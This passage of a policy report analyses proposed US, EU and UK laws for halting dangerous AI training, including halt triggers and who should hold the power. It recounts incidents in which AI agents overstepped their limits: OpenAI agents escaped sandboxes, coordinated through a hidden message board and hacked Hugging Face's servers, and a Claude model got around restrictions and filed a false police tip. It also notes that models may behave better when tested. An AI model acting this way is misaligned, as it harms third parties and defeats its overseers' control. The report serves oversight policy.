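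The two provisions can be reconciled if a developer becomes responsible for how it developed a model once it sells that model in Europe. The Commission could then examine earlier tests when judging whether the developer had managed the risks properly. Its case would be even easier if an escaped agent was running on a model already on sale, because the exemption covers only work before release. The lawyers' objection seems strong for a model that the developer never released.

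The Act also excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, and the Commission might argue that an agent that had escaped onto the internet was being tested in the real world. This argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about a system's intended use, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition.

Even if the Commission won formal proceedings, they would lead directly to a fine, and both companies could continue training in the United States. Binding commitments might achieve more, because either company could promise to isolate its models better during tests, and the Commission could enforce that promise without first winning the argument over the research exemption.

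## Bills in Washington and Westminster that would create a halt power

No law in force in the United States or the EU clearly lets an official stop a training run because the model is dangerous. Several bills of 2026 would change that, at least in part. The two with the most detailed halt powers both reached the House of Representatives on July 23. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before a disaster, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary act once an AI system had done something alarming, such as resisting a shutdown. Orders under both bills would go to AI developers. In Britain, a cybersecurity bill would regulate data centers themselves, and one MP proposed adding a clause on shutting them down.

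### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill, with two more sponsors from each party. It became H.R. 9925 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House science committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must help with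 a weapon, commit a serious crime without human oversight, or evade control.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organization as an outside auditor. If the organization decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

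The secretary would first make a preliminary determination that the risk exists, which takes less paperwork than the full finding needed later. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a few hours might be enough. If the danger is too imminent for even brief notice, the secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward.

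A provisional order binds the developer as soon as it is served. It must name the model, describe what creates the risk, set a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. It must also describe any change the developer could make to remove the danger. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic contained none of this. The secretary could also issue a narrow order that cuts off one group of users or lets training continue only while specified safeguards are working.

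The developer can then ask for an expedited hearing. It would see everything the secretary relied on, which is more than the NRC promises a nuclear licensee, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill borrows that phrase from nuclear practice without defining it. If both sides used all the time allowed, the process would run as follows:

| Day | Event |
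|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary rules, having held the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would have a ruling by day 31. The provisional order would lapse a week after the ruling, whichever side won, unless a final order replaced it.

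The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after ruling. If the secretary ruled too late, the provisional order could lapse with nothing to replace it. Another provisional order against the same work would need materially different facts, which should prevent repeated short orders like those India's government used around Jantar Mantar.

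A final order needs a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

The secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the stated conditions or the work would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply to have an order lifted early and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

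An order that idled the whole reference facility would cost about $1.35 billion over the first 45 days and about $4 billion over all 135 days. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because the order applies to a particular model and the chips could run something else.

The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a halt for six weeks. No court could review the halt during those weeks except on constitutional grounds. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

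The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day, only a third of the working price of a day's computing at the reference facility. The bill's other penalties are more likely to deter a developer. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also ask a judge for an injunction to compel compliance, without having to prove irreparable harm as is normally required.

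### What an order would reach

The bill expressly covers internal use, so a developer could not avoid an order by keeping a model in-house. It also covers new versions of the halted model and later models trained substantially on its weights or outputs.

"Development" plainly includes training, but it may not cover the start of a run. The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a new model does not qualify until it passes that point. However, the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has only "initiated the training" of such a model. The dispute hardly matters for a very large run, because the reference facility, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 eight-bit operations in about a day and a half.

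The threshold could matter more in the long run because officials can raise it by rule but cannot lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, section 8 would not cover those models until Congress lowered the threshold.

The building operator's position is less certain. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the halted work. Federal court injunctions bind outsiders in similar terms. An operator that received a copy and knowingly kept running the halted job would probably be in breach. But the bill does not require the secretary to send the operator a copy, and the operator cannot ask for a hearing.

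The harder case is a developer that refuses to stop or has lost control of its model. The operator may then be the only company able to stop the machines, but it could argue that leaving them on is not "participation." Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence requiring operators to stop the work covered by a halt when the secretary notifies them.

The definition of "affiliate" also seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary," so, read literally, it omits a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court would probably find another way to bind such a subsidiary, for example as a participant, but fixing the definition would be easier.

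### The exclusivity clause

The bill would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another statute for that purpose unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any attempt to do so would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

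The clause would protect developers from creative uses of IEEPA or the Defense Production Act. It might also help a developer facing informal pressure, because it covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model. The government's June 2026 request that OpenAI limit a release might count as such an action, if officials had based it on an imminent catastrophic risk.

The clause might not have stopped the export order against Anthropic, however, because the commerce secretary's letter cited a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could have argued that officials were really worried about Fable's ability to help with cyberattacks, since the clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" on the forbidden ground. But Anthropic would have had to prove what officials were thinking.

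Oddly, under this wording, an official who says a model is about to cause a catastrophe must follow section 8, but one who cites a smaller or more distant danger may use any other law that seems to fit. Congress could extend the clause to every action based on a model's dangers, but that might block ordinary enforcement, such as a consumer protection case over a harmful chatbot.

The exclusivity clause also has a drawback for the government. If a model attacked the electricity grid, the energy secretary might want to use section 215A of the Federal Power Act to disconnect the facility running the model, but the developer could argue that the clause forbids this. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order just as quickly, but it would have the weakness already described regarding the building's operator.

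### The FRONTIER Act since July

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he was responding to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

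Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, which is the clearest change from the July version. The July version barred states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary named laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Under the revised bill, state incident reports could continue to give federal officials evidence for a halt.

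The revised bill still relies on private verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. A breach of such a standard would have been easier for officials to prove than an imminent catastrophe. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the other House bill, H.R. 9917. It came after the same OpenAI incident, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

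The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) begins with a duty that applies before any emergency. Within 90 days of enactment, the homeland security secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to keep a working means of shutdown. They would have to be able to:

- stop inference;
- cut off all users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and
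- shut the system down.

When writing the rule, officials must consider steps milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on the system to an earlier version. They must also consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

This duty is probably the bill's most useful contribution, because even a lawful order to halt would achieve little if nobody could carry it out. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to plan for safety incidents but does not require a working off switch. The duty only requires the company to be ready to stop, whereas the limits in a reactor license require the operator to stop when something goes wrong. The bill does not require regular tests, though the secretary could presumably include them in the rule.

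The emergency power applies only after a covered incident has occurred outside structured testing. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its actions from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order proportionate action, including any of the four steps above. The homeland security secretary would not have to give notice first, and the bill sets no standard of evidence.

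A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is slow for a bill about emergencies, because officials can't respond until they know about the incident. In 15 days, a training run on a quarter of the reference facility would use more than $110 million of computing.

The company must preserve the model's weights and its activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify this through an audit, activity records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable requirement, although a developer could falsely report that it had stopped a job in a shared data center.

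The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and does not specify when the secretary must lift it.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That is twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, but the bill includes no prison term. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a developer's off switch failed on the day of the order, the developer could argue that it had a month to repair the switch without penalty. Congress should exclude emergency orders from that grace period.

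### Which companies the Kill Switch Act covers

A company is covered only if it operates an AI system, or a product containing one, that took more than $100 million of computing to develop at cloud prices. At the working price, the reference facility provides that much computing in less than three and a half days. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary must update these definitions by rule every year.

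As written, they leave out a developer that has no large commercial product, even if it is training the most capable model in the country. An established developer probably could not avoid the shutdown duty by keeping a new model unreleased, because the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity," which can include models other than the one it sells.

The secretary's power to halt training is more doubtful. The list of required shutdown steps mentions inference and user access but not training, and the definition refers to a system already "developed." The secretary could argue that an order to take "proportionate" action can include stopping a training run, since the listed steps are only examples. Given the major questions cases, adding the word "training" would be safer.

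A company that only rents out machines is not covered, because it does not operate the AI system or earn its revenue from it. A cloud company that sells customers access to another developer's model might be covered as a seller of AI, but only if it met the revenue test.

The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both. A model that had escaped control and was attacking hospitals would probably be both a covered incident and an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the homeland security secretary could not act on the catastrophic risk unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section 8, which it does not. The government could argue that the secretary was responding to the incident rather than the risk, but a court should not have to settle that while the model is still out of control.

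### Three other American proposals

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full model licensing system that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Refusing a license would keep a model off the market, but officials would need a separate power to stop the developer from training it or using it internally.

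The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on November 19. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

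Under the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could also restrict training by limiting how fast developers' models grow in capability or the "inputs" to development. If inputs included computing, CAISI could cap the amount a developer used. A developer that reached the cap would have to stop training even without an emergency order, much as a reactor has to shut down when it exceeds a license limit.

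Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest of the current proposals but criticize its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary would have to decide on emergency orders without most of the testing system meant to supply the evidence.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill to members of Congress before Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision later.

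Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The June export letter was fast, but a court order would be much harder to challenge. A law that requires a court order first could still work quickly, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. Drafters would need to make that emergency route explicit and let the judge act on preliminary evidence.

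### Britain's approach through the data center

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025 to extend the country's cybersecurity rules to more companies. As introduced, it would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the center only for its own use. A British site as large as the reference facility would far exceed both thresholds, so the bill would regulate its operator directly, regardless of which models run there or who developed them.

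The bill would also let ministers direct a regulated company to deal with a cyber threat to national security, if the action is necessary and proportionate. When announcing the bill, the government gave stronger monitoring and isolating high-risk systems as examples of such action.

This power might work well if a model in a British data center began breaking into other networks, since isolating its servers would end the attack. It would be much less suitable if the concern were that a model still in training might help someone make a biological weapon, because no network would be under attack and training could continue on isolated machines.

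Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12, which directly addresses shutting down data centers. The minister replied to it in June 2026, and the bill then went to the House of Lords. Sobel belongs to the governing party, but an amendment from an MP outside the government rarely becomes law unless ministers accept it.

A shutdown power over data centers would avoid several problems in the House bills. Shutting down a data center stops training, internal use and inference there, even if the developer refuses to cooperate or no longer controls its model. Officials would not have to prove that a model had crossed a threshold of operations or revenue. But the developer could restart the same model at a site in Texas, outside the British government's jurisdiction.

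### Reach and status

| Text | Main power | Building's operator | Training | Internal use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary orders a halt before harm occurs | Only as a knowing participant | Yes, with some doubt early in a run | Yes | Introduced and referred to committee in July; Trahan announced a revision in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary orders action after an incident | Only if it also sells access to the AI system | Doubtful | Probably, for developers with large commercial products | Introduced in the House in July |
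| MONITOR Act | Government approves models before release | None reported | None reported | None reported | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary blocks models and issues emergency halts | None reported | Yes, through limits on development | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Government asks a court to block a model | None reported | None reported | None reported | Leaked in October; not introduced |
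| UK bill with Sobel's clause | Ministers direct regulated companies; the clause addresses data center shutdown | Yes | Indirectly, by stopping the machines | Indirectly, by stopping the machines | Bill sent to the Lords after the Commons debate |

The American bills will soon lapse unless Congress passes them before its two-year term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which should help Trahan, Lieu and Schiff get hearings for their bills, but President Trump could still veto any that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and only the SAFE AI Act had a formal Republican backer among the three newest proposals.

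## Writing a trigger tied to AI risk

The OpenAI incident of July 2026, which came just before the two House bills, shows how much a trigger's wording matters. The incident developed over two months, and different triggers would have applied at different points.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs that began in May. In many of these runs, AI agents were supposed to work separately in isolated virtual computers (sandboxes) without internet access. But they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. On May 12 an agent left a note there for other agents, and on May 26 an agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. By June 26, agents had administrator access to Artifactory.

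Heavy agent traffic crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation the next day and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. By July 8, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks had rebuilt the message board, regained internet access, and begun looking for answers on other companies' systems.

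On July 11 the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until July 20, the day after a security alert.

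### Five kinds of trigger

A halt law could require officials to show any of five things:

| What officials must show | Who has the evidence first | How early it acts | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Victims, who may not know which model is responsible | After somebody has suffered | Too late |
| An incident without harm | The developer | After the model misbehaves, but possibly before outsiders suffer | Trivial incidents count, and developers have a reason not to report |
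| A dangerous capability | The developer and any outside testers | Possibly before release | It stops well-guarded models and misses abilities nobody tested |
| A failed safeguard | The developer or operator | Possibly before the model misbehaves | It stops harmless work and misses dangers the safeguard was not designed for |
| A breached license limit | The operator, and the regulator if it takes its own measurements | As early as the drafters choose | A harmless job can exceed the limit and a dangerous one can stay within it |

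**Harm** is the easiest trigger to prove to a judge, but officials may not be able to tell from the harm alone whom to stop. On July 16, officials could have learned from Hugging Face that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not which company's facility to halt.

A trigger based on **an incident without harm** would have allowed more time to act, because agents first reached the internet 46 days before they ran commands at Hugging Face. But the evidence was inside OpenAI, and the team that saw it did not make its importance clear to the people who later handled the crash. A reporting deadline should therefore start when any responsible employee learns of an incident, not when senior managers understand it.

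**A dangerous capability** shows only what a model could do. Hacking ability is also useful for defense, and after the incident OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted cybersecurity users. Models that recognize tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, so reassuring test results are weaker evidence than they seem. A dangerous capability is a much stronger reason for a halt when the developer lacks the safeguards to contain it.

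**A failed safeguard** can be simple to prove. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the evaluations in the incident. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A duty to monitor every such test would have been breached even earlier, when an unmonitored test began. The theft of model weights is also a safeguard failure.

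A license could limit the automation of AI research as well as computing power. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set required levels of "meaningful human oversight," which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Inspectors could check compliance by looking for experiments that no person had approved, although a facility could pass this check if an employee approved all experiments without reviewing them.

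Developers hold most of the evidence for all of these except harm. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which is too slow for an emergency. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The auditors could become a second source of evidence if the law lets them report urgent concerns to the regulator.

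### Developers' own pause rules

AI developers already have policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it. The policy would have to identify the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how the developer uses its assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

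A halt law could use these thresholds as triggers, but the developer could change them before a model reached them. The bill would let the developer revise its policy and publish a justification up to 30 days later. A license would need to set its own minimum thresholds, or at least prevent a revision from taking effect while a model is close to the old threshold.

Developers also act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. In August 2026 OpenAI required monitoring whenever its Astra-class models use tools, because they "may have cyber-critical capabilities." A law that required proof of a capability would therefore apply later than the companies' own policies. A more sensible law would require extra safeguards when a developer cannot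 rule out the capability, and would allow a halt if those safeguards are missing.

Under OpenAI's rules since the incident, staff are also expected to pause an activity when the company's monitoring system sends one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. A false alarm that stopped a job on a quarter of the reference facility for two hours would cost about $625,000 in lost computing.

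OpenAI has also accepted longer pauses. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release, and on August 26 its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A company can evidently consider a halt of several weeks worth the expense. But OpenAI chose the terms and could end the pause whenever it liked, so its rules can't replace a power to stop a developer that disagrees.

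### Would the Kill Switch Act cover the OpenAI incident?

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident as an example when they introduced the bill, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from his office. Yet OpenAI could argue that the bill does not cover the incident.

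The U.S. House of Representatives' text covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and repeats the exclusion in its definition of loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement about the incident that the models were taking part in an internal evaluation in a "highly isolated environment."

The bill's definition of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, would not help OpenAI much. It requires a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and they were not a simulation. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing." Since it defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, OpenAI could argue that other structured testing does not need such an environment.

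The better reading is that an attack on another company is not part of a test, even if it began during one. OpenAI had no plan to test Hugging Face's servers, and a judge would be reluctant to exclude the event that the sponsors cited. The homeland security secretary would probably win this argument, but should not have to make it during an emergency.

A broad exclusion would also cover companies other than OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

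OpenAI could also argue that its models pursued the goal it intended, though by methods it did not intend. The bill defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, and OpenAI said its models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, the task it had given them. The secretary could reply that the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission, which is a method. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group.

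The secretary might have a stronger case over the events of May, even though no other company had been attacked then. Those agents were in training, so the testing exclusion would not obviously apply. However, the bill might not cover a model that is still in training.

### Would it meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold?

The known harm was far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Any drop in Hugging Face's value as a company because of the news would not count, because the U.S. House of Representatives' text excludes lost equity value from property damage.

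But the bill's test concerns future harm, so the actual damage does not determine whether it was met. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a kind of conduct the bill lists. By July 12 they had administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. An official who knew this could have argued that they might tamper with models that other companies download, and that the damage could exceed $1 billion. That argument might have been enough for a provisional order, although it would have relied on a guess about what the agents would do next.

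No official could have known this on July 12, because OpenAI did not know it either. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 and linked them to Hugging Face the next day. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. By the time the government could have learned who was responsible, the danger was receding and the case for an *imminent* catastrophe was weak, so the threshold would probably not have been met in time to help.

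The bill has a lower category, the "critical safety incident," which includes loss of control without any minimum harm. Such an incident leads to a report, but officials would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk to order a halt. The category also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior." This testing exception is better than the Kill Switch Act's because it depends on the test's purpose, so a test designed to measure hacking inside a sandbox would not excuse an attack outside it.

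### The false murder tip

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a less serious group of incidents. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

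Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

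The Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion fits this case better than it fits OpenAI's, because Anthropic deliberately sent the model to live websites. The police had not agreed to take part, but the bill does not list such agreement as a condition of the exclusion. Haiku 4.5 might also have cost too little to train to be covered by the bill.

The exclusion would not cover actions during Anthropic's ordinary internal use. The bill sets no minimum severity for a loss of control, so using a link shortener to evade a limit might technically count as one. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so it might only cut off the model's internet access. Anthropic had already turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of these incidents came close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

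The delay in discovering the tip is more worrying than the tip itself. The model submitted it on July 18, but neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until the company found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting period would have started only then, so a report on October 13, 87 days after the event, would have been on time. A halt law that relies on incidents needs a duty to look for them as well as report them.

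Anthropic considers these incidents significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it reported in July and September. In its September assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so a trigger based only on concealment would have missed those incidents too.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple rule can help officials compare the danger with the cost. They should halt the work if

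$$p \times H \times a > c \times d$$

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if the work continues, *H* is the size of the harm in dollars, *a* is the share of that harm the halt would avert, *c* is the daily cost of the halt, and *d* is the number of days it lasts.

At $30 million a day, halting the whole reference facility costs $60 million for two days and $1.35 billion for 45 days. If the halt would avert half the expected harm, these are the lowest probabilities that would justify it:

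| Size of the harm | 2-day halt | 45-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $1 billion | 12% | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 1.2% | 27% |
| $100 billion | 0.12% | 2.7% |

By this measure, a $1 billion harm, roughly the FRONTIER Act's property threshold, would not justify shutting the whole facility for 45 days even if the harm were certain. The threshold for deaths leads to a similar result, since 51 deaths would count as about $660 million if officials valued each life at $13 million.

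A narrower order is much easier to justify. Stopping a job that uses 1 percent of the facility for 45 days costs $13.5 million, so a 2.7 percent chance of a $1 billion harm would be enough. Stopping the same job for two days costs only $600,000. Officials probably would have needed something closer to this shorter order at OpenAI in early July, when they could have stopped the hacking tests without halting the rest of the company's work.

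The share of harm averted is the easiest number to overestimate. A two-day halt that only delays a dangerous run averts almost nothing unless somebody uses the time to fix the problem. A halt also averts almost nothing if the developer can move the work to another site.

A short halt can be worthwhile for what officials learn during it. Suppose they see a 3 percent chance of a $20 billion harm and expect a halt to avert half of it. The expected benefit is $300 million, enough to justify a two-day halt but not a 45-day one. If an investigation during those two days raises the probability to 30 percent, the expected benefit becomes $3 billion and the longer halt is justified. If it lowers the probability to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit is only $10 million and work should resume.

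The rule treats a dollar of lost computing like a dollar of harm, even though a government can compensate a company for lost time but cannot bring back the dead or recall stolen model weights. Officials should count irreversible harm more heavily, though no formula will determine how much more.

The probability may also be little more than a guess. If one expert estimates 0.1 percent and another 10 percent, the expected benefit in the last example ranges from $10 million to $1 billion. The rule then supports a two-day halt under the higher estimate but not the lower one, and averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement.

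A halt would also affect users, who could be paying as much as $137 million a day for the service and presumably value it at more than that. Some could switch to another model, but a hospital might not be able to do so mid-shift.

For these reasons, the rule should guide officials but not become the legal test. A company could challenge every number in it, and a judge would have no good way to choose between the competing figures. The rule is more useful for comparing a short halt with a long one, or halting one job with halting a whole site.

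### An illustrative tiered trigger

The Kill Switch Act has the beginnings of a tiered approach. When writing the shutdown rule, the secretary must consider milder measures meant for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But the secretary could not order any of them until an incident had occurred.

The illustrative clause below would let officials act on weaker evidence, but only briefly and narrowly. It does not come from any bill, and its time limits are placeholders.

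> (1) The regulator may order the operator or tenant to stop one job, or disconnect it from outside systems, for up to 48 hours if there is a credible alert that a required safeguard has failed or a model has acted outside its permissions. The order ends early if the tenant shows that the alert was false.
>
> (2) The regulator may stop all work on a model at every licensed facility for up to 14 days if it has adequate evidence that
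> (a) the model has evaded its developer's control; or
> (b) the model may have a dangerous capability listed in the license, and a safeguard the license requires for that capability is missing.
>
> (3) The regulator may stop as much of a facility as necessary for up to 45 days if it finds it more likely than not that continued work would create a material risk of death, serious injury or major damage outside the facility, and that no narrower order would be enough.
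>
> (4) An event during a test counts if the model affects a system or person that the test plan did not include, or that had not agreed to take part.
>
> (5) Orders based on the same facts may not exceed 45 days in total.

Like the illustrative banking clause, part (3) requires a likely risk, not likely harm.

At OpenAI, the internet access in late May would have met part (1), and the agents' administrator access in June would probably have met part (2)(a). The attack on Hugging Face would have counted under part (4), even though it began in a test. OpenAI's account contains no sign that officials would have needed to shut down a whole facility under part (3). Anthropic's false tip would have justified an order under part (1) at most.

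None of this would have worked unless the alerts had reached the regulator. A 48-hour order is pointless if the developer has 15 days to report, so the license should require a report within hours and give inspectors direct access to the most severe alerts.

The clause would also sometimes restrict officials too much. When the evidence is thin but the possible danger is enormous, the decision rule might favor stopping the whole site for two days, while part (1) would let officials stop only one job. Drafters could make an exception for cases where the regulator cannot tell which job is responsible. Operators would then have a good reason to keep clear records of what each tenant is running, because those records could keep the rest of the site open.

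## Who should hold the power

The tiered trigger gives its powers to "the regulator." That could mean a cabinet secretary, as in both House bills, or an inspector in the building. The choice affects how quickly a halt happens and how easily somebody could abuse it. There are at least seven candidates:

| Holder | Speed once informed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
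| President | Minutes | Depends on advisers | Independent of the company, but a party politician | Voters and Congress; limited court review |
| Cabinet secretary | Hours | Can call on a department's experts | The President can fire them | Congress and the courts |
| Multi-member commission | Days, unless members are on call | High, if the members are specialists | Some, because several people must agree | Published votes and reasons |
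| Agency staff | Hours | High | Some civil service protection | Their superiors |
| Inspector on site | Minutes | Knows the facility well, the model less so | Far from politics, but may grow close to the company | Their superiors and a review body |
| Judge | Hours or days, after somebody applies | Low | Very high | Written reasons and appeals |
| Operator's safety officer | Minutes | Very high | Low, because the company pays them | The company and the regulator |

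The people nearest the machines usually learn of a problem first, but the public can more easily hold a senior official responsible. Mining and workplace safety laws let people close to the danger make the first decision.

### Mine inspectors' withdrawal orders

In the United States, one federal inspector can close part of a mine without asking a superior. Section 107(a) of the Mine Act, as quoted by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), allows this when the inspector finds an "imminent danger," even if the company has broken no rule. The act defines imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the company can fix it.

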